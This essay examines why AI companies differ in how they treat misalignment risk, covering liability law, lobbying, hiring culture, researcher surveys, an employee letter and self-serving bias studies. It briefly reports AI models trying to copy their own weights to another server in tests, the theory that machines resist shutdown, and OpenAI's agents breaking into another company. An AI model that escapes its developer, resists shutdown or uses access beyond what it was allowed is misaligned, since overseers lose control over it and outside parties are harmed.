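In American negligence law, an injured person usually has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk. In 1947, Judge Learned Hand expressed this test as a formula. A defendant is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss.

Suppose monitoring an AI agent would have cost $5 million, and the developer had published an estimate of a 1-in-1,000 chance that an unmonitored agent would do $10 billion of damage. By the developer's own estimate, the expected damage (P × L) is $10 million, twice the cost of the precaution. If the developer had instead called the danger speculative, the plaintiff would need expert witnesses to establish P, and the developer's experts could dispute every figure. Courts rarely do this calculation so literally, but lawyers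 do argue about its parts. Proof that a company knew of a danger and ignored it can also support punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation to punish the defendant.

Florida has used this approach against OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed against the company and Altman on 1 June, concerns alleged harm from ChatGPT use, including suicides and a mass shooting at Florida State University. Attorney General James Uthmeier said the defendants had "ignored internal and external safety warnings" (Fortune (2026)). Under a heading that accuses them of knowing ChatGPT's dangers, the state quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. It also quotes the company's warning that AI it could not align might cause human extinction, and alleges that OpenAI gave its alignment team 1% to 2% of its computing power after promising 20%.

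These are allegations, and the remarks about extinction are weak evidence for the harms in the case. Someone who feared superhuman machines in 2015 did not necessarily foresee that a chatbot would give a teenager bad advice about drugs. The state makes a better argument by quoting OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which disclosed that the model might give advice on committing crimes. From this the state infers that OpenAI had known of the problem for years. Safety researchers want developers to publish findings like this, but company lawyers who read the complaint will see that such findings can be used against the company in court.

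Keeping quiet gives a company only limited protection, however, because courts usually ask what a reasonable developer should have foreseen, not just what this developer admitted. A plaintiff suing Meta over a runaway agent could point to its rivals' frameworks, the European code, and SB 53, whose findings list loss of control among the dangers of advanced AI. A denial becomes less useful as more such documents appear.

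Regulators also don't need an admission once something has gone wrong. After OpenAI's agents broke into another company, a group of state attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have violated state and federal laws, including consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

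A company may be legally safer if it discloses a risk. Sellers can often defend themselves by showing that they warned their customers, and companies routinely describe unlikely dangers to investors for a similar reason. Not every company therefore has a legal incentive to deny risks. The main legal danger is admitting a risk and then doing little about it, which is what Florida accuses OpenAI of.

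### The 2014 dinner

Metz, a *New York Times* reporter, has provided the most direct evidence that concern about lawmakers influenced what Zuckerberg wanted people to say. Zuckerberg hosted Musk for dinner at his Palo Alto home in November 2014, soon after Musk had described AI as potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The researchers Zuckerberg had invited failed to persuade Musk that he was wrong.

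The account is valuable because it shows that concern about regulation came before the other commercial motives. At the time of the dinner, Facebook's AI laboratory was less than a year old, nobody had proposed a law on frontier models, and the company did not yet have Llama models to give away.

The 2014 dinner does not show that Zuckerberg was insincere. People usually try to change the mind of someone they think is mistaken, and bringing experts to argue with Musk suggests that Zuckerberg expected them to persuade him. He could have believed both that Musk was wrong and that Musk's mistake would lead to bad laws. Metz is also reporting Zuckerberg's motive secondhand, presumably from people who were there or knew the two men, and one dinner in 2014 is weak evidence for a claim about a policy that Meta published in 2025.

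### Who opposed SB 1047

SB 1047 gave every large developer the same choice at the same time, in the summer of 2024.

| Company | What its leaders had said about the risk | Position on SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Distant or theoretical | Opposed |
| Google | Hassabis had warned of extinction; Pichai had said little | Opposed |
| OpenAI | Altman had warned of extinction | Opposed, and called for federal rules instead |
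| Anthropic | Warned of extinction | Asked for changes, then wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the costs |
| xAI | Musk had warned for a decade | Musk said the state should probably pass it |

Opposition to the bill is therefore weak evidence of what a company believed about the danger, because a company can accept the danger and still object to who regulates it or how. Google and OpenAI opposed the bill although their leaders had warned of catastrophe and did not retract those warnings. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate the most serious risks, and that a state law would slow innovation and drive talented people out of California.

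The two companies that favoured the bill had both warned about the risk, and neither had called it theoretical. Anthropic's support was qualified, and one of the changes it had asked for, less enforcement before any harm occurred, would have reduced its own burden too. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, including some from companies that opposed the bill, urged Newsom to sign it.

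### Lobbying and election money

Federal disclosures show that Meta spent about $26 million on lobbying in 2025, up from about $24 million in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent around $3 million. The gap has more to do with the size of the companies than with AI. Meta also lobbies on children's safety, privacy and competition, and the disclosures do not divide spending by subject, so it is unclear how much of the $26 million concerned frontier models.

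Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state rules on AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. Its first named target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a safety law for frontier developers. Meta also set up political funds that year, including one with $20 million for California, and the *New York Times* reported in February 2026 that the company was preparing to spend $65 million on state elections. That month, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

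Meta's spending is good evidence that it wants to limit state regulation of AI, but it does little to explain why Meta called misalignment theoretical, because Brockman funded a similar campaign while OpenAI's framework covered AI that improves itself. Anthropic's donation is at least consistent with its warnings, since it helps candidates who would regulate the company.

### The tobacco comparison

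Cigarette companies are the standard example of an industry that called a danger unproven to avoid regulation and lawsuits. In December 1953, after studies linked smoking to lung cancer, the heads of the main American manufacturers met in New York and hired a public relations firm. In January 1954 they published a "Frank Statement" in hundreds of newspapers, disputing the evidence and promising to pay for research. For decades they said publicly that the question remained open.

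The tobacco companies' private papers were very different from their public statements. A chemist at R.J. Reynolds reviewed the research in 1953 and accepted that it pointed to a link with cancer. The chief lawyer at Brown & Williamson wrote in 1963 that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. In 1969 an executive there wrote, "Doubt is our product."

The public learned of this because someone leaked thousands of pages in 1994 and state lawsuits then forced tobacco companies to hand over millions more. In 1998 the largest manufacturers agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that the companies had conspired to deceive the public.

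Kessler could compare the companies' public statements with what their own staff wrote at the time, and could check both against a medical fact that nobody could reasonably dispute by then. She also had evidence that the companies had coordinated their message. For misalignment, no internal document on the public record shows that Meta's or Nvidia's leaders privately thought loss of control was a serious danger while publicly calling it distant. There is also no count of victims to compare with their statements. Nor did developers agree on a message, since many warned about the danger while others dismissed it.

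*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists corporate indifference among the factors that make every AI risk worse, and describes it as companies accepting known risks when profits are at stake. That description only fits a company that knew of the risk. Kessler could establish what the tobacco companies knew, but the claim that Meta knew misalignment was dangerous is still a guess.

The closest parallel within the AI industry is OpenAI, which did issue warnings. Florida's case against the company relies on a gap between what it said about safety and what its staff allegedly saw inside, which Florida can point to because Altman and others said so much in public. Meta had a comparable experience with its social networks in 2021, when a former employee, Frances Haugen, released internal research showing that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies, while the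 company was publicly defending the product. So Meta does study the harm its products do, and such studies can leak. The lack of a similar leak about misalignment is mild evidence that no damning study exists.

A lack of documents showing that a company knows of a danger is only mild evidence that it doesn't, because a company that never looks for a danger produces no documents about it. Tobacco companies had reason to do some of their research at arm's length or have lawyers supervise it, and an AI developer could choose not to run a test at all. The new laws make it harder to avoid testing. SB 53 requires regular assessments of the risk from in-house models and protects safety staff who report violations, and the European code requires tests for loss of control. If a company's private findings ever contradict its public statements, investigators should have a better chance of proving it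 than they would have had in 2024.

### Where the explanation falls short

In February 2025, when no law required it, Meta published thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks. SB 1047 and SB 53 both cover these risks, and legislators find them easier to understand than misalignment. A company that only wanted to avoid giving lawmakers material would have had reason to keep quiet about them as well as misalignment.

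A company might have a legal reason to acknowledge the risk of misuse but not of misalignment. If a terrorist uses a model to make a weapon, the developer can argue that most of the blame belongs to the terrorist. If a model does harm on its own initiative, the developer has no criminal to blame. A company worried about lawsuits would therefore be more reluctant to write about misalignment than about misuse. Meta showed this reluctance, but the legal explanation for it is an inference that no statement by Meta supports. Meta would have shown the same reluctance if its staff just thought that terrorists were the more likely danger.

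The wish to avoid regulation also can't explain why companies facing the same laws behaved differently. SB 53 applies to both Meta and OpenAI if they train models of the required size, and both had opposed its predecessor, but only one of them had left autonomous behaviour out of its framework. The motive probably matters more when a company already doubts the risk. An executive who thinks loss of control is remote sees no benefit in writing about it, so even a small legal burden is enough reason to leave it out. A company whose staff fear the danger may accept the same burden.

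Since 2025 the law has also discouraged developers from treating misalignment as speculative. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model text that developers can adapt, uses colours to show which passages come from the European code and which from SB 53. It always selects loss of control for assessment, because the code does. A sceptical company that started from this text would have to delete loss of control to leave it out and, if it had signed the code, explain the deletion to the AI Office.

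A framework that names loss of control is therefore weaker evidence of concern than it was before these rules existed. Mistral and Cohere signed the code, although Mensch had mocked the idea of artificial general intelligence and Cohere's own framework had no entry for autonomous behaviour. If they build models advanced enough for the safety chapter to apply, they will have to write about loss of control whether or not they consider it a real risk. Naver's entry is stronger evidence, because the company named the risk even though it does not appear among the code's signatories.

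## Research cultures and who gets hired

Meta and OpenAI faced the same laws but produced different safety frameworks, perhaps because different people wrote them. A laboratory's founders recruit people they know and trust, who tend to share their view of what AI might become. The group then comes to agree, mostly without discussion, on what counts as a good reason to worry. When staff write the company's framework, they include only the risks that meet this standard.

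A laboratory's staff can come to share a view of AI risk without anyone suppressing dissent. *The People Make the Place* (1987), by the psychologist Benjamin Schneider, describes how people are attracted to organisations that resemble them, organisations select people who fit, and those who don't fit leave. Suppose half of all AI researchers take loss of control seriously. If they are four times as likely as the other half to join one laboratory, and a quarter as likely to join another, they will make up 80% of the first laboratory's staff and 20% of the second's. Departures widen the gap. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI, and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on aligning very capable systems, joined Anthropic after resigning in May 2024. He complained publicly when he resigned that safety had taken second place to products.

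A developer's standard of evidence is harder to observe than its hiring. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt has described two approaches to AI safety, which Field (2025) uses to interpret his survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* People who take the engineering approach start from failures in existing systems and ask which are already serious or likely to get worse. People who take the philosophical approach think about the limit of very advanced systems and accept thought experiments that would be implausible for current ones. In early 2025, an engineer could still have seen no need for a safety threshold for models escaping their developer. The evaluation group Apollo Research had reported in December 2024 that models tried to copy what they took to be their own weights to another server, but only in contrived tests. Someone who accepted instrumental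 convergence, the theory that almost any goal gives a machine reason to resist shutdown, would already have wanted a threshold.

### What the founders set out to do

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, and in a 2011 interview for the online forum LessWrong he called AI his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second. OpenAI's founders said when they announced the laboratory in December 2015 that it was hard to imagine how much good human-level AI could do, or how much damage it could do if people built or used it badly. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that its founders started the company because they thought AI might matter as much as the industrial revolution and were not confident that it would go well.

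In these accounts, developers describe themselves, and Anthropic published its account in the month it launched its chatbot. Legg's remark is the most persuasive, because DeepMind was then a tiny start-up with no product to promote and few people were paying attention.

Facebook hired LeCun in December 2013 to set up its AI laboratory, known as FAIR, and he kept his professorship at New York University. He aimed for major advances in artificial intelligence, but he built the laboratory on the habits of academic machine learning. Its researchers published openly and supported their claims with reproducible results on existing systems. Researchers trained to work that way will ask for a demonstration of misalignment before planning for it.

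Nvidia began in 1993 as a maker of graphics chips and came to AI because researchers found those chips good for training neural networks. Aidan Gomez, who co-wrote the 2017 Google paper that today's language models build on, co-founded Cohere, which sells models to businesses, in 2019. At the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, according to Swoboda and colleagues, he contrasted "doomsday scenarios" and long-term risks with immediate and tangible ones. Arthur Mensch left DeepMind to start Mistral in 2023 with two researchers from Meta.

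The twelve frameworks in METR's 2025 comparison allow a rough test of whether a company's founding purpose matters. Five came from companies whose founders set out to build general AI (Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the coding company Magic), and all five had an entry for autonomous behaviour. Of the other seven, those from Amazon, Microsoft and Naver had one, while those from Meta, Nvidia, Cohere and G42 did not. If founding purpose made no difference, there would be about a 7% chance of all four omissions falling in the second group. That is suggestive, but sorting the companies involves some judgement, and the groups also differ in business, since none of the first five depends on open weights or selling chips.

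Where researchers trained is a poor guide to their views on misalignment. LeCun worked in Hinton's laboratory in Toronto after his doctorate and later alongside Bengio at Bell Labs, and he disagrees with both of them. Nick Frosst, another of Cohere's founders, worked with Hinton at Google. Mensch spent several years at DeepMind and still compared talk of artificial general intelligence to religion. If research culture does explain the split, it probably does so more through selection than through teaching, with people moving towards colleagues who already think as they do.

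### What AI researchers believe

The hiring explanation works only if both views of misalignment are common enough among researchers for companies to recruit from either side. Surveys show that they are, although their questions differ a lot.

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its fourth round in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), in December 2024 it surveyed people who had published in 2023 at six leading venues, mostly machine-learning conferences. Respondents put the chance that future advances in AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. In the 2023 round, reported in the preprint *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The jump in the median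 exaggerates the change because respondents favour round numbers. The mean rose by only about two points.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report a seemingly opposite result in *What are AI researchers worried about?* In the summer of 2024, they asked researchers who had published AI papers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4.0% gave answers about alignment and control. More respondents named malicious use (10.6%), incorrect or inappropriate use (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). About 5% were most worried by hype. The University College London team concludes that most AI researchers think of AI as a normal technology in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense.

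| Survey | Asked | Invited | Analysed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | 19,874 | 1,580 | Median 10% chance of extinction or similar loss of power |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 99,516 | 4,260 | 3% name existential risk as their greatest worry |
| Field | Published February 2025 | 1,090 | 111 | 77% think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks |

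The results are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of disaster at 10% and still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. O'Donovan and colleagues asked about priorities, so their 3% supports the claim that other harms come first, which is close to Meta's position of February 2025. It doesn't show that researchers think the risk is negligible. In the AI Impacts survey, 51% of those who answered any version of the extinction question put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

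Survey wording can also overstate concern. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts is an organisation focused on existential risk and that it treats researchers as if they could foresee the future. AI Impacts asked in which year there would be an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined answer was 2042. For automating every occupation, it was 2098. Respondents who gave dates 56 years apart for such similar events probably had no settled view. The extinction question also covers any route to disaster, including misuse, so it overstates concern about misalignment alone.

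Many researchers also share LeCun's doubt about present methods. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. FAIR's scepticism about language models was therefore common in the field it recruited from.

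Only one of these surveys, a small one from October 2026, came after that summer's incidents. Cybernews, an online publication, questioned 103 AI researchers, and Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than 40% put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or more. When asked for the main danger of the next ten years, 37.9% named malicious use, which was still the most common answer. This is roughly the pattern of 2024, though a survey this small could have missed a moderate change.

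### What low response rates allow one to conclude

About one in ten of the people AI Impacts invited responded. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started their survey. 5.3% finished it, and the analysis covers 4.3% of those invited.

The main doubt about AI Impacts' 51% is who chose to answer. With nearly 1,500 answers, chance alone would move the figure by only two or three points. But if researchers who worry about extinction were twice as likely as others to respond, a true share of 34% would show up as 51%. If they were half as likely, perhaps because they were busy or tired of the subject, the true share would be about 68%. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. The survey establishes only that at least 3.8% of those invited hold the view, since about 760 people said so.

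Self-selection can have large effects. Before the talks at a public event on AI risk at Harvard, organisers asked the audience a version of the AI Impacts question. The mean answer was 50.5%, compared with the researchers' 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap partly to who attends such events, along with changes in wording and the two years between the surveys.

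The surveys can support the claim that at least a substantial minority of published AI researchers take catastrophe seriously, but they can't establish what the share is. Comparisons between rounds of the same survey are more reliable, provided the same kinds of people keep responding. The surveys are less useful for explaining what companies say, because they appear to include relatively few company staff. AI Impacts drew its sample from published papers, and its researchers think staff of frontier companies are probably underrepresented because those companies publish less and less. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations.

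### Do doubters know the arguments?

If a group's standards decide what its members find credible, some members may never have encountered the arguments that persuade other groups. Field tested this by emailing 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, to ask how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety and from machine learning.

| Concept | Never heard of it, or only heard of it |
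|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than people) | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% |
| Logistic regression (a basic statistical method) | 2% |
| Empirical risk minimisation (a textbook principle of machine learning) | 43% |

Only 21% said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. Field writes in his abstract that this was the share who had heard of it, but his own figures put that share higher. For comparison, the last line of the table shows that four in ten respondents were equally vague about a standard idea in their own subject. Some respondents may have been familiar with the idea of instrumental convergence but not the term, since 51% agreed that advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation and control.

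People who knew the safety concepts were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, against 41% of the rest. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity rather than real disagreement. He may be right, but the link is weaker than he suggests. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read the safety literature.

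Field's experiment is some evidence against ignorance as the cause. He gave each participant a short text, usually a warning about advanced technology, then asked the same questions again, and their opinions barely changed. Five minutes of reading is a weak test, but the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's much longer exercise also barely changed their views.

Field also reports answers by occupation, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

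| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Respondents from industry and academia gave similar answers. Those in industry were slightly more inclined to call the risks overstated and slightly less inclined to call AGI distant, but the published averages imply that there were only about 14 of them, and chance would routinely produce differences of 0.3 points in a group that small. The gap between safety researchers and everyone else was much larger, at 1.7 points. There were only about seven safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the survey,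 so their answers may not be typical either. Still, a gap that large is hard to attribute to chance, and it fits the idea that people's opinions are more closely tied to their subfield than to their type of employer. If so, a company's views would depend on how many safety researchers it hires and how much say they have.

Interviews reach some people whom surveys miss. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Seventeen expected companies or governments to keep the most advanced research systems for internal use. A hand-picked sample of 25 can't represent the profession, but the answers show that some researchers worry less about a rogue AI than about fast progress that outsiders can't see.

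### The July 2026 letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of a dozen AI organisations published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and warned that AI might then improve too fast for people to understand or control the new systems. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing progress. Six weeks later, Amodei took up the same theme in his essay, which had nearly the same title.

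akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list on the day it appeared, when it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The shares of staff in the table come from a calculation by Andrew Trask that thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduced. Trask made it slightly later, with a few more signatures, and took the headcounts from LinkedIn. For Google he used a headcount of about 10,000, which is roughly the size of Google DeepMind. Some of the signatories work elsewhere in Google, so the rate is probably too high for DeepMind and far too high for the whole company.

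| Employer | Signatories on 28 July | Share of all signatories | Share of the company's staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 1.9% (of Google DeepMind's headcount only) |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | Not calculated |
| All others | 18 | 2% | Not calculated |

The others included Thinking Machines, Microsoft and Amazon. Mistral had one signatory, who was anonymous, and nobody on the list is identified as working for Nvidia or Cohere. thezvi thought xAI was conspicuously absent, though Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) reported that some xAI employees were among the 1,273 people who had signed by 30 July. A signing rate for Meta would mean little, because the company employs tens of thousands of people who don't work on AI.

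The order of the table fits the cultural explanation. Anthropic, whose founders left another laboratory to concentrate on safety, has the highest signing rate, and companies that grew out of products or chips have few signatories or none. But signing was also easiest where management approved. Amodei signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter as companies. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An OpenAI engineer who signed was therefore not dissenting, and the signature is little evidence of whether staff there reached their view independently.

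A signature is also weak evidence of what the signer believes. The Decoder noted that the signatories did not agree with one another and that the text calls for neither a stop nor a pause. Danny Sawyer of Google signed although he thought that trying to slow AI without careful preparation could do more harm than good. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic called building machines smarter than people without international governance "an insane and suicidal thing to do". Someone who thought loss of control very unlikely could still sign as a precaution.

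### The gap at Meta

The 62 signatures from Meta are more significant than their number suggests because the company did not endorse the letter. On the day it came out, Zuckerberg published an argument for giving everyone access to "personal superintelligence" as a safeguard against a future controlled by a few companies and governments (Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) lists the two side by side). His statement does not directly contradict the letter, but it is based on a different fear. In September he rejected industry-wide coordination, which the signatories wanted governments to make possible.

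The signatories at Meta included senior staff such as Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of its AI division, whose signature Fortune (2026) also reported, Dawn Song, a vice-president for AI research, and Summer Yue, the director of alignment and risk. Several others worked on safety evaluations and preparedness. Meta employees made up about one in twenty of the signatories but wrote at least 12 of the 70 public comments. Zhao wrote that AI exceeding the best people on almost every measure of intelligence was very close and would bring unprecedented social and safety risks. Jason Bohrer, a safety researcher, listed loss of control among risks that "are real". Michael Tontchev, who leads the platform for Meta's safety tests, expected superhuman AI within three to ten years and did not think the means of controlling it would be ready. Song was more guarded. She called deliberate pacing a potentially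 extreme measure that might never be needed, but wanted the tools for it built anyway.

In July 2026, the people at Meta with the most direct knowledge of misalignment were publicly more worried about it than the company's chief executive, so the culture of its research staff can't explain his statements. He may be expressing an opinion he has voiced since 2016, or responding to commercial pressures that his scientists feel less. Because he controls the company he founded, he can also keep a view that his recruits don't share, and if he does, the culture that matters is that of a very small group at the top.

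The gap is limited evidence. Sixty-two people signed, and the list doesn't show whether the many who did not sign disagreed, never saw it, or did not want to contradict their employer. It also dates from July 2026, a few days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company. One of Meta's signatories, Walker Smith, cited that incident as a warning sign, and some of the others might not have signed a year earlier.

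The list also does not show who took part in writing Meta's first framework. Zhao came to Meta from OpenAI in the summer of 2025, months after Meta published that framework, and LeCun has since left. Meta had recruited from a laboratory where concern about loss of control was common, and its next framework covered the risk. One would expect this sequence if the cultural explanation were right, although Zuckerberg's public remarks did not follow his new scientists' views.

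## How self-interest can produce sincere belief

Zuckerberg may really believe that the worried scientists at his own company are mistaken, and he also gains if the public agrees with him. Both can be true because people often come to sincerely believe what benefits them, which psychologists call self-serving bias. Arguments about AI companies tend to treat sincerity and self-interest as rival explanations, with critics looking for signs that an executive is lying and defenders replying that he means what he says. A company can also end up with convenient opinions without anyone changing their mind, because of the people it attracts and promotes.

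### A lawsuit with two honest sides

The economists Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and Colin Camerer and the law professor Samuel Issacharoff wanted to know why some lawsuits go to trial when both sides would save money by settling. In a series of experiments in the 1990s, they gave students the papers from a real Texas case, in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000, and assigned each student a side at random. Both sides read the same 27 pages and knew that they had. Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, a set of lecture notes, describes what came next:

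- Each student wrote down what a neutral person would consider a fair settlement, and guessed how much a judge who had read the same papers had awarded. A guess within $5,000 of the award earned a small bonus.
- Each pair then had 30 minutes to settle. Every five minutes without a deal cost each side $5,000 in pretend legal fees.
- If the pair failed, the judge's award applied. It was $30,560, which neither side knew in advance.

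In *Crowd sourcing and data analytics*, Chao, Robertson and Yokum (2018) summarise the first experiment, which had 160 participants. On average, plaintiffs expected the judge to award $38,953 and defendants expected $24,426. They disagreed even more about the fair amount, which plaintiffs put at $37,028 and defendants at $19,318.

The students had little reason to lie. According to Landeo's *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions* (2014), the researchers in the 1995 version of the experiment promised not to show anyone's answers to the other side. A plaintiff therefore could not use an inflated guess in bargaining, and a bad guess lost the bonus. This makes the gap between the two sides' guesses good evidence of what they believed.

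Pairs who disagreed more about the likely award were also less likely to settle. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff ran the case with 49 pairs of business students in *Creating Convergence* (1997). In pairs that settled, the two students' predictions of the award differed by $6,562 on average, compared with $41,800 in pairs that didn't. Among pairs who negotiated in the ordinary way, 35% failed to settle.

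These figures alone do not show that biased beliefs caused the failures to settle, since stubborn people might both guess optimistically and bargain badly. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995) tested this by varying when the students learned their side. Some knew it before they read the papers, while others read the papers and wrote down their two figures before finding out. Both groups then bargained over the same money. About 28% of pairs who knew their side from the start failed to settle, compared with about 6% of those who learned it afterwards.

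The students also rated how much weight a judge would give to 16 arguments, eight for each side. According to Landeo, the two sides' ratings differed more when students knew their side while reading. Self-interest apparently influences people most while they are still working out what the evidence means, and much less once they have made up their minds.

In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. As before, students who knew their side first settled less often, but the effect was substantially smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured a model with no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still judged the replication successful, and found that the way students weighed the legal arguments fully accounted for the effect on settlement. The size of the bias is therefore much less certain than the original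 figures suggest.

### Why good intentions don't remove it

The bias can appear quickly. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, studied 391 law students who argued a mock Supreme Court case about insider trading. Most learned their side no more than 40 minutes before predicting the result. More than half of those who argued for the petitioner expected the petitioner to win, compared with fewer than 20% of those who argued for the respondent. Reminding students that they were no longer advocates and should answer as neutral observers made no detectable difference.

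Paying people to be accurate doesn't seem to reduce bias much either. In *Role Induced Bias in Court*, Christoph Engel and Andreas Glöckner had participants act as defence counsel or prosecutor and then predict the court's ruling. Their role still biased their predictions after they had stopped playing it, even when they expected a substantial reward for a correct answer. Stark and Milyavsky (2019) report in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* that the reward was 100 euros.

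Spamann prefers the term "role-induced bias" because people who keep a belief after losing any motive for it may simply have built a coherent story around the side they argued. Executives spend years making their company's case to investors, recruits and officials, and may come to believe it through repetition as much as through greed.

Babcock and her colleagues also tried warning people about the bias. Participants expected their opponents to show it but seemed to consider themselves immune. In the 1997 results, asking each side to list the weaknesses in its own case before negotiating worked better.

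| | Ordinary negotiation | After listing own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between predicted awards | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average legal fees per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Later results are mixed. Stark and Milyavsky tested 468 law students and found that the exercise reduced bias in predictions of the award but not in judgements of fairness. They also report that other researchers could not reproduce the benefit among practising lawyers with real cases, perhaps because those lawyers had more invested in the outcome.

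### From students to executives

Leaders of AI companies have far more money and reputation at stake than a student with a one-dollar bonus. They are also more experienced, but experience may not protect them from self-serving bias. Chao and colleagues describe a study of 481 American litigators, who gave themselves a median 70% chance of achieving their minimum goal in a current case. Only 56% achieved it. Spamann notes that evidence from real lawyers is hard to interpret because they choose which side to work for, whereas the experimenters assigned the students' sides.

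Outside the laboratory, self-interest can also affect which comparisons people find natural. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study of pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. When the researchers asked which towns were comparable, school boards listed towns with low salaries and unions listed towns with high ones, according to Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie*. Union-board pairs whose lists barely overlapped were more likely to end up with a strike. Autor notes that some of the answers may have been tactical. Disputes about AI also depend heavily on comparisons. LeCun compares AI to jet airliners and the printing press, while many worried forecasters compare it to the arrival of humans among other species, and nobody can look up which comparison is correct.

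The evidence on misalignment is unsettled enough that self-interest can easily influence how people read it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, informed people still disagreed widely after weeks of debate. The students also learned the judge's award at the end of the session, so an overconfident plaintiff found out about the mistake, but an executive who is wrong about the next fifty years won't find out in time to learn from it.

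But the experiments also suggest that self-interest has a limited effect on belief. Plaintiffs with a $100,000 claim did not convince themselves that they would get all of it, and self-interest shifted the average guess by thousands of dollars in an already ambiguous case. It probably cannot explain the whole disagreement between Huang and Amodei about AI, because forecasters with no company to defend disagreed almost as widely.

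### Paying for research

Medicine offers some of the best measurements of how funding is related to scientific conclusions. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome*, a review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, was updated in 2017. It combined 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies by who paid for them. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 27% more likely to report favourable results on whether the product worked, and 34% more likely to reach favourable overall conclusions. If 50 of every 100 independent studies reported favourable results, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would.

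The sponsored studies did no worse on the usual quality checks and slightly better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. So faked data or careless work is probably not the main cause of the difference in results. A manufacturer can choose a weak competing drug as the comparison, measure the outcomes on which its product does well, or leave disappointing studies unpublished. It may also pay only for trials of products that already look promising, in which case some of the difference would be real.

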